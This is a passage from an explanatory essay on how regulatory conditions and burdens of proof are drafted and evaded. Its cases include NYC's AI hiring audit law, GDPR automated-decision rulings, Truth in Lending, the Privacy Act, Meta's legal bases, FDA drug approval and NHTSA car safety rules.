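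Employers also have a reason to resolve doubts in their favour. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fine of at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But bias auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the study began. This suggests selective publication, although the researchers could not prove it.

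The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem when it reviewed the posted bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

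The figures of 1 and 17 reflect how carefully officials read the reports they had, much more than who the law covers. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. All of them had therefore already accepted, at least in practice, that the law applied to them. An employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt could not have been in the sample.

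The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look for violations nobody had complained about. Those steps would have been the most likely to find employers who were wrongly staying silent. The researchers had thought the law gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it did and that the city rarely used that power.

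Public agencies can also exempt themselves. Government Technology describes another Comptroller's report, on AI in New York State agencies, which found that the Department of Motor Vehicles had "exempted" its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined that the policy applied. In this case, auditors could see that the exemption was in dispute because the technology office had made its own determination.

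### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This limit had long been a concern, according to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. On a narrow reading, a bank could let software decide on loans, have an employee click "confirm", and owe applicants nothing under the article.

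The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted the condition in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative report on her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and gave a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

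In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Scoring by SCHUFA, the credit agency, was plainly automated. On the third condition, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. It held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

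The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation and the bank could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it individually. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the article's exceptions, such as authorisation by law. The National Law Review notes that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid authorisation. That court already had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their production.

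The judges located the decision at an earlier point in the process, where no human was involved, without weakening the word "solely". The ruling may therefore reach well beyond credit. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection authority said that organisations often use AI systems in a similar way, to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

However, the ruling depends on whether a decision relies "strongly" on a score, which is a matter of degree. The Wiesbaden court had already found strong reliance as a fact, so the CJEU did not have to say how much reliance is enough. A score that leads to refusal in 60 percent of cases would be much harder to classify. New York's rules also depend on how much weight a score carries, but they leave the employer to judge that, whereas in the SCHUFA case a court judged it from evidence of what usually happened to applicants with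 low scores.

Once Article 22 applies, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the GDPR's right of access. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet then sent her information showing that she had very good credit, and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a court ruled that this was not a sufficient explanation. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so, saying the company had done enough, so the customer went back to court.

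An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given the woman it scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert thought the company should also provide a list of scores the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers.

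The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave people a right to an explanation, though not the kind the expert had in mind. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this requirement, because ordinary people could not follow it. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the person would have passed if they had lived at their current address for three years instead of one. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, so it must not describe a method the company did not use.

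Companies can also use trade secrets to avoid a duty. Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU ruled this out. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes the information is secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests, so the company can no longer decide the matter itself. But the ruling came more than five years after the customer had won her case in Austria, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

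### The case against covering too much

A broad condition applies a duty to uses that harm nobody. A law requiring bias audits of all software used in hiring would cover a spreadsheet that sorts applications by date. The 1977 commission wanted the Privacy Act to cover more records, but it gave a similar example. When a federal employee signed for office equipment every day, the Act seemed to require the agency to provide a statement each time explaining its legal authority to ask for the signature. Officials who must follow such a rule may start treating the whole law as a formality. The commission also opposed extending the Act to all private companies, partly because it thought uniform rules would give the government an unprecedented role in monitoring how information moves through society.

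Critics of the GDPR make the same argument today. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, data protection authorities have interpreted the regulation so broadly that it has become a "law of everything", and they would read any new exemptions narrowly. The European Commission has proposed to relax Article 22 as part of its simplification of EU data rules. One change would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal moves away from a general ban. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the member states' draft appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. The final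 text has not been settled.

Cost figures for the Privacy Act suggest that people can overestimate such burdens. In 1974 OMB expected the Act to cost $200–300 million a year, plus $100 million to start up. In 1977 it put the start-up cost at about $29 million and the first year's running cost at about $37 million. These figures are for the Act's narrow test, so they do not show what the commission's broader version would have cost. The objection about trivial uses is still valid, but drafters can often meet it by adjusting the duty. For example, the Defense Department gave patients a single statement covering 222 medical forms and put up posters in offices where staff routinely filled in forms.

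### Which wording is harder to avoid

Nobody has tested different conditions side by side under the same regulator, so any ranking of them has to be inferred from these cases. A useful comparison is the easiest way to avoid triggering each condition, and how that would affect the person the law is meant to protect.

| Condition | Cheapest way out | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act: staff retrieve the record by name or identifier | File and search by something else | Loses the right to see the record; the agency still has it |
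| The 1977 proposal: the agency could find the record without unreasonable expense | Make records genuinely hard to find | Loses access, but the agency can use the record less easily too |
| Local Law 144: the score outweighs every other criterion | Decide privately that it doesn't | Gets no audit or notice; the score may count as much as before |
| Article 22, if only the final decision counts | Have an employee approve each result | Gets no explanation; the result is usually the same |
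| Article 22 after the SCHUFA ruling: the lender draws strongly on the score | Give real weight to other evidence | Gets a decision that depends less on the machine |

In this comparison, the last of the five conditions looks best. A lender can still escape it, but mostly by doing what the law was trying to achieve. Colorado's test of whether an AI system "materially influences" a decision could work similarly if someone other than the system's user can check the answer, and so could Local Law 144. If employers had to give the city a short written reason for treating a tool as exempt, the city could at least see which employers to ask, and researchers could begin to estimate how many tools the law covers.

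Another advantage of the 1977 proposal is that its reach grows with technology. An agency that would have needed a week to find a memo in 1977 might find it in seconds now, so the memo would have become an accessible record without any change in the law. This growth could also make the proposal very broad, because modern search software might turn nearly every email that mentions someone into an accessible record. Agencies would then have to check each email for information about other people before releasing it.

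The conditions that are harder to avoid are also harder to apply. An official can usually find out quickly whether staff look up a file by name. Deciding whether a search is unreasonably expensive, or whether a bank draws strongly on a score, takes evidence and judgment, and two officials could reasonably disagree.

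## Fixed requirements and open standards

Judging each case on its facts costs money, and so does writing a requirement so precise that nobody has to judge. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, built an economic theory on this trade-off. Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, compared the cost of rules, fixed in advance, with that of standards, judged afterwards. The argument goes like this:

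1. A rule costs more to write. Its drafters must work out the right conduct for every situation it will cover, including some that will never arise.
2. A standard costs more to apply. A company has to guess how a court would judge its conduct, often with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to work out the answer for itself.
3. Lawmakers pay for the writing once, but companies and courts pay for the application every time the question comes up.
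4. A rule is therefore cheaper for conduct that is common and much the same from case to case, and a standard is cheaper for conduct that is rare or varied.

Suppose a regulator wants companies to delete old customer records. It could spend $2 million writing a schedule of deletion dates for each industry, or $200,000 writing a standard that companies keep records "no longer than necessary". A company would spend $100 looking up its date in the schedule, or $1,000 on advice about the standard. The schedule costs $1.8 million more to write but saves each company $900, so it pays for itself once 2,000 companies have used it. With 500 companies, the schedule costs $2.05 million in total and the standard costs $0.7 million. With 50,000 companies, the schedule costs $7 million and the standard costs $50.2 million.

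People are also more likely to look up the law when doing so takes little time or money, so a slightly wrong rule may still produce better behaviour than a standard that is too difficult or expensive to interpret. Kaplow also treated complexity as separate from the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a simple rule and a tax code is a complicated one, so the common objection that rules catch harmless conduct applies mostly to simple rules.

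Two assumptions in the arithmetic often fail: that the regulator writes the rule only once, and that companies want a quick answer. A company that profits from a disputed practice gains from every year the dispute lasts.

### A formula for the price of credit

Consumer credit ought to suit a fixed rule, because lenders make millions of similar loans. Before the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, they quoted prices in incompatible ways. A car dealer might charge "5 percent add-on", meaning 5 percent of the original loan for each year. On $3,000 over three years, the charge was $450, and the buyer made 36 payments of $95.83. Because the buyer repaid the loan monthly and owed only about half of it on average, the yearly rate on the money owed was about 9.3 percent. A credit union charging 0.75 percent a month on the unpaid balance, or 9 percent a year, was cheaper but sounded more expensive.

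The Act required every lender to state an annual percentage rate (APR), calculated in one prescribed way. For a loan with *n* equal monthly payments of *P*, the lender finds the monthly rate *i* that satisfies

amount financed = P/(1 + i) + P/(1 + i)² + … + P/(1 + i)ⁿ

and multiplies it by 12. This was hard to do in 1968 without a computer, and lenders had argued for years that no such law could work. Cedric Kroll, the Treasury's actuary, and his colleagues then produced tables that did the calculation. President Johnson thanked Kroll by name at the signing, in a speech quoted by Durkin (2008), in *Should Consumer Disclosures Be Updated?* The Federal Reserve Board spent about a year writing the detailed rules, Regulation Z, which took effect in July 1969.

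The formula itself caused little trouble. Durkin explains that most of the disputes were about which payments count as the cost of credit. If a borrower buys life insurance along with a loan, someone has to decide whether the premium is part of the price of the loan. The drafters had fixed the calculation exactly but left one of its inputs open to argument.

Borrowers had a strong reason to claim violations, because a lender who broke the disclosure rules owed twice the finance charge, with a minimum of $100 and a maximum of $1,000, plus the borrower's legal fees, and the borrower did not have to prove any loss. *A Functional Analysis of Truth in Lending* (Landers and Rohner, 1979) describes how strictly courts read the requirements. In some sales, two official terms, such as "unpaid balance" and "amount financed", stood for the same number, but courts still required sellers to print both.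 One trial court found a violation because a form did not state the number of payments, although a borrower could have counted them. The judges were strict because someone comparing two forms could not be expected to know that two different terms meant the same thing.

The law journal article *Truth in Lending Simplification* (1980) reports that people filed more than 14,000 lawsuits on major Regulation Z issues in about a decade. The Board issued 65 official interpretations, and its staff published about 1,500 letters. In 1978 the Board told Congress that more than 80 percent of the financial institutions examined had failed to comply. That figure probably includes many trivial errors, but a rule that four in five institutions break is not giving them the easy certainty that Kaplow's theory predicts. Lenders kept revising their forms to follow the latest ruling, and Keeler's *The Truth in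 Lending Simplification and Reform Act of 1980* (1983) points out that each revision was another chance to make a mistake.

The letters could also weaken the law. A lender that followed certain staff letters was immune from lawsuits, and the public had no chance to comment on them until 1978. Landers and Rohner note that one letter allowed a seller to give the credit disclosures after the customer had taken the product home and used it, as long as the customer could still cancel.

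Congress rewrote the Act in 1980 and required the Board to publish model forms. A lender that used them properly was safe from claims about anything except the numbers. Lenders got at least six months to adapt to each new regulation. A stated APR could now differ from the true one by up to an eighth of a percentage point. Under the old rounding rule, as the agencies read it, a lender whose true rate was 12.3 percent had to print 12.25. Congress also limited the fixed damages to violations involving the more important disclosures.

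Most of these changes made the rule easier to follow while keeping it a fixed requirement. Lenders had detailed requirements whose exact meaning they often learned only when a borrower sued. That uncertainty, rather than excessive precision, seems to have been their trouble, since a model form is more precise than the text it replaces.

The simplification did not last. Senator Douglas's first draft, in 1960, was three and a half pages long and required two figures, the total charge in dollars and the yearly rate. Durkin's list for 2007 has 20 items for an ordinary instalment loan and 31 for a credit card, though some apply only in certain cases. Legislators found it easiest to answer each objection by adding a provision, and later legislators added summaries because the disclosures had become too long to read.

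### What borrowers did with the figures

Congress wanted consumers to compare credit terms before borrowing. Landers and Rohner thought the disclosure statement could hardly ever achieve this, because a car dealer cannot fill it in until the buyer has agreed on the price, down payment, trade-in and repayment schedule, and by then the buyer has mentally bought the car. Many buyers also had few alternatives. A national commission reported that the customer could not have paid cash in 72 percent of credit sales. A 9 percent loan elsewhere does not help someone who would not qualify for it. Landers and Rohner wrote that the studies available in 1979 uniformly showed that disclosure had virtually no effect on individual transactions.

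Durkin, an economist who had worked on national surveys of consumer credit, gives a more favorable account. In 1977, 62 percent of people asked which terms of a car loan mattered most named the interest rate first. About a quarter of people with instalment loans had looked for information about other lenders or terms, rising to about a third in the 1990s. Roughly nine in ten of those who looked found what they wanted. In 2005, more than three-fifths of cardholders said they checked their APR at least four or five times a year. The share was about four-fifths among those who owed $4,500 or more, and two-fifths among those who owed nothing.

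These surveys rely on what people said they did, and without a comparison group they cannot separate the Act's effects from those of better schooling or the internet. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Landers and Rohner were writing about the form at the signing table, and they accepted that the Act had affected the earlier stage when customers phone round and lenders have to quote their rates as APRs. The quoted rate may also have helped people who never phoned anyone, because a lender usually cannot tell which customers have compared prices and so has to offer all of them a competitive rate. The National Commission on Consumer Finance made this argument in 1972 for the general market, but not for low-income borrowers, who had fewer lenders to choose from.

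The formula also became less useful over time. It suited fixed-rate loans, but from 1978 federal regulators gradually let lenders offer mortgages whose rate followed a market index. Nobody can state the true yearly cost of such a loan in advance without guessing future interest rates. Keeler cites a 1982 survey which found that most consumers who had heard of the newer mortgages did not understand how they worked. A borrower could therefore receive a correct APR without knowing about the loan's main risk.

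### "Routine use" in the Privacy Act

Congress wrote a much looser provision into the Privacy Act of 1974. The act requires agencies to get written consent before disclosing a record, with some exceptions. The widest is for a "routine use", which is a disclosure for a purpose "compatible with" the one for which the agency collected the information. The agency publishes its routine uses in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and in practice decides for itself what is compatible.

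The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) describes two agencies that took very different approaches to sharing records. In September 1976 the US Marshals Service, which guards federal courts and transports prisoners, announced that it might give a record to any federal agency that asked for it in deciding on a licence, grant or other benefit. The Social Security Administration stopped sending benefit data to the Railroad Retirement Board, which had used them to check unemployment claims, because it concluded that this disclosure could not be a routine use. The Board estimated that losing the data led to more than $85,000 a year in unnecessary payments.

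Most agencies read the routine use exception broadly when the recipient was an investigator. The Act had a separate provision for law enforcement, which required the head of the requesting agency to ask in writing and specify the activity. Agencies avoided this requirement by listing disclosures to law enforcement among their routine uses. A field agent could then decide whether to share a file when a colleague in another agency telephoned.

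The routine use exception was also useful. Congress had forgotten to let agencies answer members of Congress who were helping a constituent, so agencies refused to talk to congressional caseworkers. OMB suggested that agencies declare such answers a routine use, and they all did. If the law had allowed only a fixed list of disclosures, members would have had to wait for an amendment.

Courts eventually gave the word "compatible" a more definite meaning. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), investigators had sent a file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. A federal appeals court held that the reasons for collecting and for disclosing a record must have a "meaningful degree of convergence", and that the file's relevance to the employer was not enough. Kaplow's theory predicts this, because each ruling on a standard makes the next case easier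 to decide, until the standard works partly like a rule. But the ruling came 15 years after the Act, because few people learn that an agency has passed on their file and fewer still sue.

### Meta's three legal grounds

Three of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data could plausibly cover advertising based on what people do online. The processing may be necessary for a contract with the person, it may be necessary for the company's legitimate interests, provided the person's own interests do not outweigh them, or the person may have consented. Meta, formerly Facebook, has tried all three in turn.

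When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Meta required users to accept new terms of service and argued that personalised advertising was part of the service it had contracted to provide. The privacy group noyb filed complaints that day. Ireland's regulator, which has the lead on Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, accepted the contract argument in a 2021 draft decision. Ten other national authorities objected. The European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator in December 2022, and the regulator announced the final decision against Meta in January 2023.

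In April 2023 Meta switched to legitimate interests as its legal basis. That July the CJEU ruled in a case over a 2019 order against Meta by Germany's competition authority. The court held that a company relying on a contract must show that the processing is objectively indispensable to that contract, and it doubted that personalised content was. It also held that users of a free social network do not reasonably expect it to use their data for advertising without their consent, so legitimate interests could not justify that use. But the court added that a network could offer people who refuse an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

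Meta then asked for consent. From November 2023 a user could accept personalised advertising or pay €9.99 a month on the web, and more on a phone. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that large platforms offering only this choice could not, in most cases, obtain valid consent. Meta later cut the price and added a free version with less personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission found that the original choice had broken the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law for the largest platforms. That December, Meta committed to offering its users a new choice from January 2026.

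| Meta's ground | Period | Time until a binding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | May 2018 to April 2023 | 4 years and 7 months |
| Legitimate interests | April to November 2023 | 3 months, in a case already under way |
| Consent or payment | From November 2023 | 17 months, under a different law |

Later answers came faster, which fits the theory, but after each one the dispute moved to another open term. After the judges had dealt with "necessary", the parties argued about what makes a fee "appropriate" and consent free. Meanwhile Meta went on selling personalised advertising. In the deletion example above, uncertainty only cost companies money, $1,000 each for legal advice. For Meta, legal advice was a small expense compared with the revenue from the disputed practice, so it benefited from a standard that was slow to settle.

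A rule could have settled the matter in 2018, for instance by prohibiting advertising based on tracking unless people can refuse it at no charge. But it would also have applied to newspapers that let readers choose between tracking and a subscription, and newspapers have far less power over their readers than Meta has over its users. The Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by applying only to companies that the Commission has designated, and its duties are narrower. The Commission reached its decision 13 months after those duties began to bind Meta. Some of that speed must come from having a single enforcer, since under the GDPR the Irish regulator had to deal with objections from regulators in other countries.

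### Would a stricter Privacy Act have been worse?

The 1977 commission admitted that agencies had used the Act's flexibility "to contravene its spirit", but it opposed making the law less flexible. It predicted that doing so would raise costs dramatically and that new technology would let agencies get around any rigid wording. It thought it better to tell agencies what to achieve and let them decide how.

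The prediction about technology was sound. The Act's one rigid test, whether staff retrieve a record by name, already failed to cover computer searches in the 1970s, and the APR had similar trouble with variable-rate mortgages. The prediction about cost is weaker, because the commission's evidence came mainly from agencies that, as it acknowledged, had overestimated the cost of the existing Act several times over.

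The commission's findings on individual requirements also do not clearly favour either fixed or open drafting. An open duty to collect only "relevant and necessary" information seems to have led agencies to trim some forms. This was a modest result, but *The Privacy Act of 1974: An Overview* (1976), a note in the Duke Law Journal, had predicted little practical effect if agencies were left to decide what was necessary. The duty to collect information directly from the person concerned, "to the greatest extent practicable", apparently changed nothing. The more specific limits on collecting Social Security numbers apparently changed nothing either, because Congress had exempted nearly every existing federal use. A ban on recording how people exercise their First Amendment rights had an exception for law enforcement, and almost every agency can claim to do some law enforcement.

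Among the fixed duties, the annual notice describing each record system worked fairly well. Many notices were vague, but they gave outsiders an inventory they could not have compiled themselves. The statement agencies had to print on forms did worse, with little visible effect on how much agencies asked or whether people answered, since someone applying for a benefit can seldom refuse to fill in the form. Credit disclosures followed much the same pattern. A rate quoted over the phone reached borrowers while they could still go elsewhere, but the form they received at signing mostly gave lenders a compliance task.

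A fixed requirement therefore seems to change practice when it gives people information they can still act on, and when the party it binds cannot choose the inputs or claim a broad exception. Otherwise it tends to produce paperwork. More precise wording would not have made the Privacy Act's printed statements useful to a benefit applicant.

On disclosure, the commission preferred flexibility except for sensitive records. It praised the Tax Reform Act of 1976, in which Congress had specified who may see tax returns and for what purposes, and wanted similar laws wherever people have to hand over detailed information. Congress has had to amend the tax list many times since, as the theory predicts for a rule in a changing field. For other records, the commission proposed keeping the routine use exception and adding a second test, whether the disclosure fits what people could reasonably expect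 when they gave the information. The Marshals Service would have found it hard to argue that a prisoner expected his file to appear in a grant application. But the Service itself would have been the first to apply the test, and Congress never enacted it.

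## Who has to prove safety or harm

Applying a rule or a standard requires facts, and facts about a new product are often missing. When they are, the party with the burden of proof loses. Suppose companies want to sell 40 new products that nobody has properly tested, and four of them are dangerous. If makers must prove safety before sale, the law keeps the four off the market, along with the 36 harmless products until their makers test them. If a regulator must prove harm, all 40 go on sale.

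The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. A company that cannot sell a product without testing it has a reason to pay for the test, but if it can sell until someone proves harm, it may prefer not to find out whether the product is harmful.

Congress put the right to safety into effect through three laws that assign the burden of proof very differently, although Kennedy had asked only for the one on drugs. A drug maker has to convince a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it. A carmaker certifies that its own cars meet standards the regulator has had to justify. A ladder maker can usually sell a ladder without first proving to anyone that it is safe, and a regulator that wants to change that has to justify doing so.

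### Drugs: proof before sale

Before 1962 a drug maker had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA had at most 180 days to object, and if it did not, the drug could go on sale. The 1962 amendments removed the time limit and barred sale until the FDA approved the drug. They also required the maker to show that the drug was effective, meaning that it did what the maker claimed, but not that it was better than older drugs.

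A company must send the FDA its plan for human trials, along with the results of earlier laboratory and animal tests. The FDA can stop the trials or order changes. Small trials usually establish a tolerable dose, and larger ones compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment. To get approval, the company must then apply with "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Doctors' testimonials do not meet this standard.

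Congress extended the effectiveness requirement to drugs already on sale. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had approved more than 3,400 drugs for safety alone, and it hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess them. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes how the agency reviewed the Academy's reports, published its findings, and let makers that disagreed ask for a hearing. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed the FDA to refuse a hearing to a maker that could not point to any well-controlled studies. A maker that lost had to stop selling the drug for the unproven use.

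By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 pending, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Almost a third of the products it had decided on had failed. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes a much lower estimate of "around 600" approvals withdrawn over safety or effectiveness in the FDA's entire history. The two figures count different things, since one approval can cover several products and makers can give up a drug without a formal withdrawal.

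The review still has five open proceedings, including one on amphetamines. The FDA issued its final decision on a group of hormone combinations on 27 May 2026, in a file it had opened in 1976. It lets the drugs stay on sale until it decides. Their makers have to prove the same thing as the maker of a new drug, but they earn money during each year of delay, while the maker of a new drug loses money. The burden of proof therefore protected patients much less when the drug was already on the market.

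### Did the drug law cost more than it saved?

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the amendments had harmed the people they were meant to protect. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs containing a compound never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman, an economist, had to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law. His model treats companies as closing a gap:

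new drugs this year = *k* × (drugs companies want on the market − drugs already developed)

In Peltzman's model, the number of new drugs that companies want to introduce depends on prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier. Using data for 1948 to 1962, he estimated that companies closed about 67% of the gap between actual and desired introductions each year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than appeared, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the 1962 amendments. He also found that American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

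He then estimated the missing drugs' value from what buyers had been willing to pay for earlier ones. If many of the earlier drugs had been useless, demand for them would have fallen as doctors learned this and stopped prescribing them, but it hardly fell. Peltzman concluded that ineffective drugs had wasted little money and that the law had kept out good and bad drugs alike. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

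The prediction rests on 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. The model attributes that fall to the size of the market, but a model fitted to so few years may forecast badly. Economists who later used Britain as a control found that drug research had become less productive there too, though by a smaller amount, which suggests that the amendments caused only part of the American decline.

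Peltzman's own checks against expert opinion also support his case less than he thought. He sorted new drugs by the American Medical Association's evaluations, counting a drug as doubtful if it seemed ineffective or had a cheaper equivalent. The doubtful share fell by about half, from 16 of 80 drugs in 1960–62 to nine of 94 in 1964–70, and he calculated about a 7 percent chance of a difference that large arising by luck. He discounted the drop because the money wasted on doubtful drugs had fallen roughly in line with the value of new drugs as a whole.

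That comparison covers only new compounds. Peltzman acknowledged in a footnote that the AMA's experts were most critical of products that combined existing drugs, but he left these out because the waste would have been hard to calculate. Combinations made up about 80 percent of a category whose introductions fell from 298 a year to 94. The 5 to 10 percent also excludes any harm unsafe drugs might have done, because he dealt with safety elsewhere.

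The main disagreement is about whether buyers learn from experience. A doctor whose patients recover from a cold cannot tell whether the pills helped, since most colds end anyway. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes how an expert panel accepted oral phenylephrine, a decongestant, although only a few of 14 studies had shown any benefit. People had been buying it for about 50 years when the FDA announced in November 2024 that it planned to remove it from the list of approved decongestants. Steady demand is therefore poor evidence that a drug works. The failure rate of almost one-third in the FDA's review of old drugs supports the same conclusion, although that review was still under way when Peltzman wrote.

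Peltzman was probably right that waiting for proof harms patients in ways official statistics miss, because nobody can identify the people an unsold drug would have saved. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies his approach to recent policy, finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. It also finds that easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices enough to outweigh a loss of innovation. But the vaccine makers still ran large controlled trials before the FDA authorised their vaccines, so the gain came from deciding faster, not from dropping the requirement for proof. The fall in new drugs was not permanent either. Under the same basic requirement, the FDA approved 55 novel drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, though these figures use a somewhat different count.

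### Cars: standards, recalls and airbags

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 split the burden of proof between the regulator and manufacturers. The agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes performance standards. These set the result a car must achieve in a test, such as a limit on the force on a dummy's chest in a crash, and leave the design to the manufacturer. Each standard must be practicable and objective and meet a need for safety, and a manufacturer can challenge it in court before complying. Once the standard is in force, the manufacturer certifies its own cars and needs no approval to sell them. NHTSA buys and tests some cars and has to prove any violation.

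Congress wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to push companies into developing technology they would not have developed themselves. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 history of the agency, explains why this mostly failed. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology was practicable, but that evidence did not exist because manufacturers had no reason to install the technology until a rule forced them to.

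Public opinion was an obstacle too. In 1972 a court struck down most of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the test dummy was not specified objectively enough. The court left in place an alternative, a device that kept a car from starting until people buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring it.

NHTSA tried again in 1977 with a rule that would have phased in automatic protection from the 1982 model year. The government estimated that the rule could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, and by 1981 they planned to put belts in about 99 percent of new cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach. Under Reagan, NHTSA withdrew the rule, reasoning that people would detach the belts and that it could no longer be sure the benefit would justify a cost of about $1 billion.

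An insurance company sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA. The justices held that the agency had to justify withdrawing a rule as it would justify making one, because Congress had not told it simply to leave the market alone. They unanimously faulted NHTSA for never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. By five to four, they also rejected its reasoning on automatic belts, because people who buckle up only sometimes might well leave an automatic belt attached. An agency may act under uncertainty, but it has to explain why the uncertainty supports withdrawing the rule.

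Whoever wants to change an existing rule therefore has to justify the change, and in this case that requirement helped safety. But the ruling did not put airbags into cars. In 1984 the government issued a new rule that would lapse if enough states made seat belts compulsory, and many states passed such laws. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all cars from the 1998 model year.

Meanwhile NHTSA had turned to recalls. To force one, it had only to show that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles. It did not have to find the cause or show that anyone had been hurt. Recalls covered about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70, over 39 million in 1976–80 and 147 million in 2011–15. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that recalls prevent many deaths, and they roughly estimate that recalls cost $4 billion a year. According to NHTSA's figures, vehicle failures other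 than poor maintenance cause less than 1 percent of crashes. One statistical study they cite did find that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10 percent. NHTSA has never calculated the programme's benefits.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told Congress in 2013 that the evidence did not support the claim that NHTSA had retreated from issuing rules to relying on recalls. NHTSA had continued to issue many rules, and recalls had not jumped after its court victories. He accepted that rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in the next decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the later rules had little effect. Of the lives NHTSA credited its standards with saving in 2002, 97.5 percent were attributed to seven standards that originated in the early 1970s or before.

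Many later rules required what manufacturers were already doing. When NHTSA finally required rear-view cameras in 2014, they were already standard or optional on 85 percent of vehicles, up from 5 percent in 2005. Grieving parents had campaigned for the rule, and Congress had ordered it. The delay made the rule easy to defend, even though NHTSA put its cost at $15.9 million or more per life saved, well above the $6.1 million it normally used as the value of a life.

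### How many lives the car standards saved

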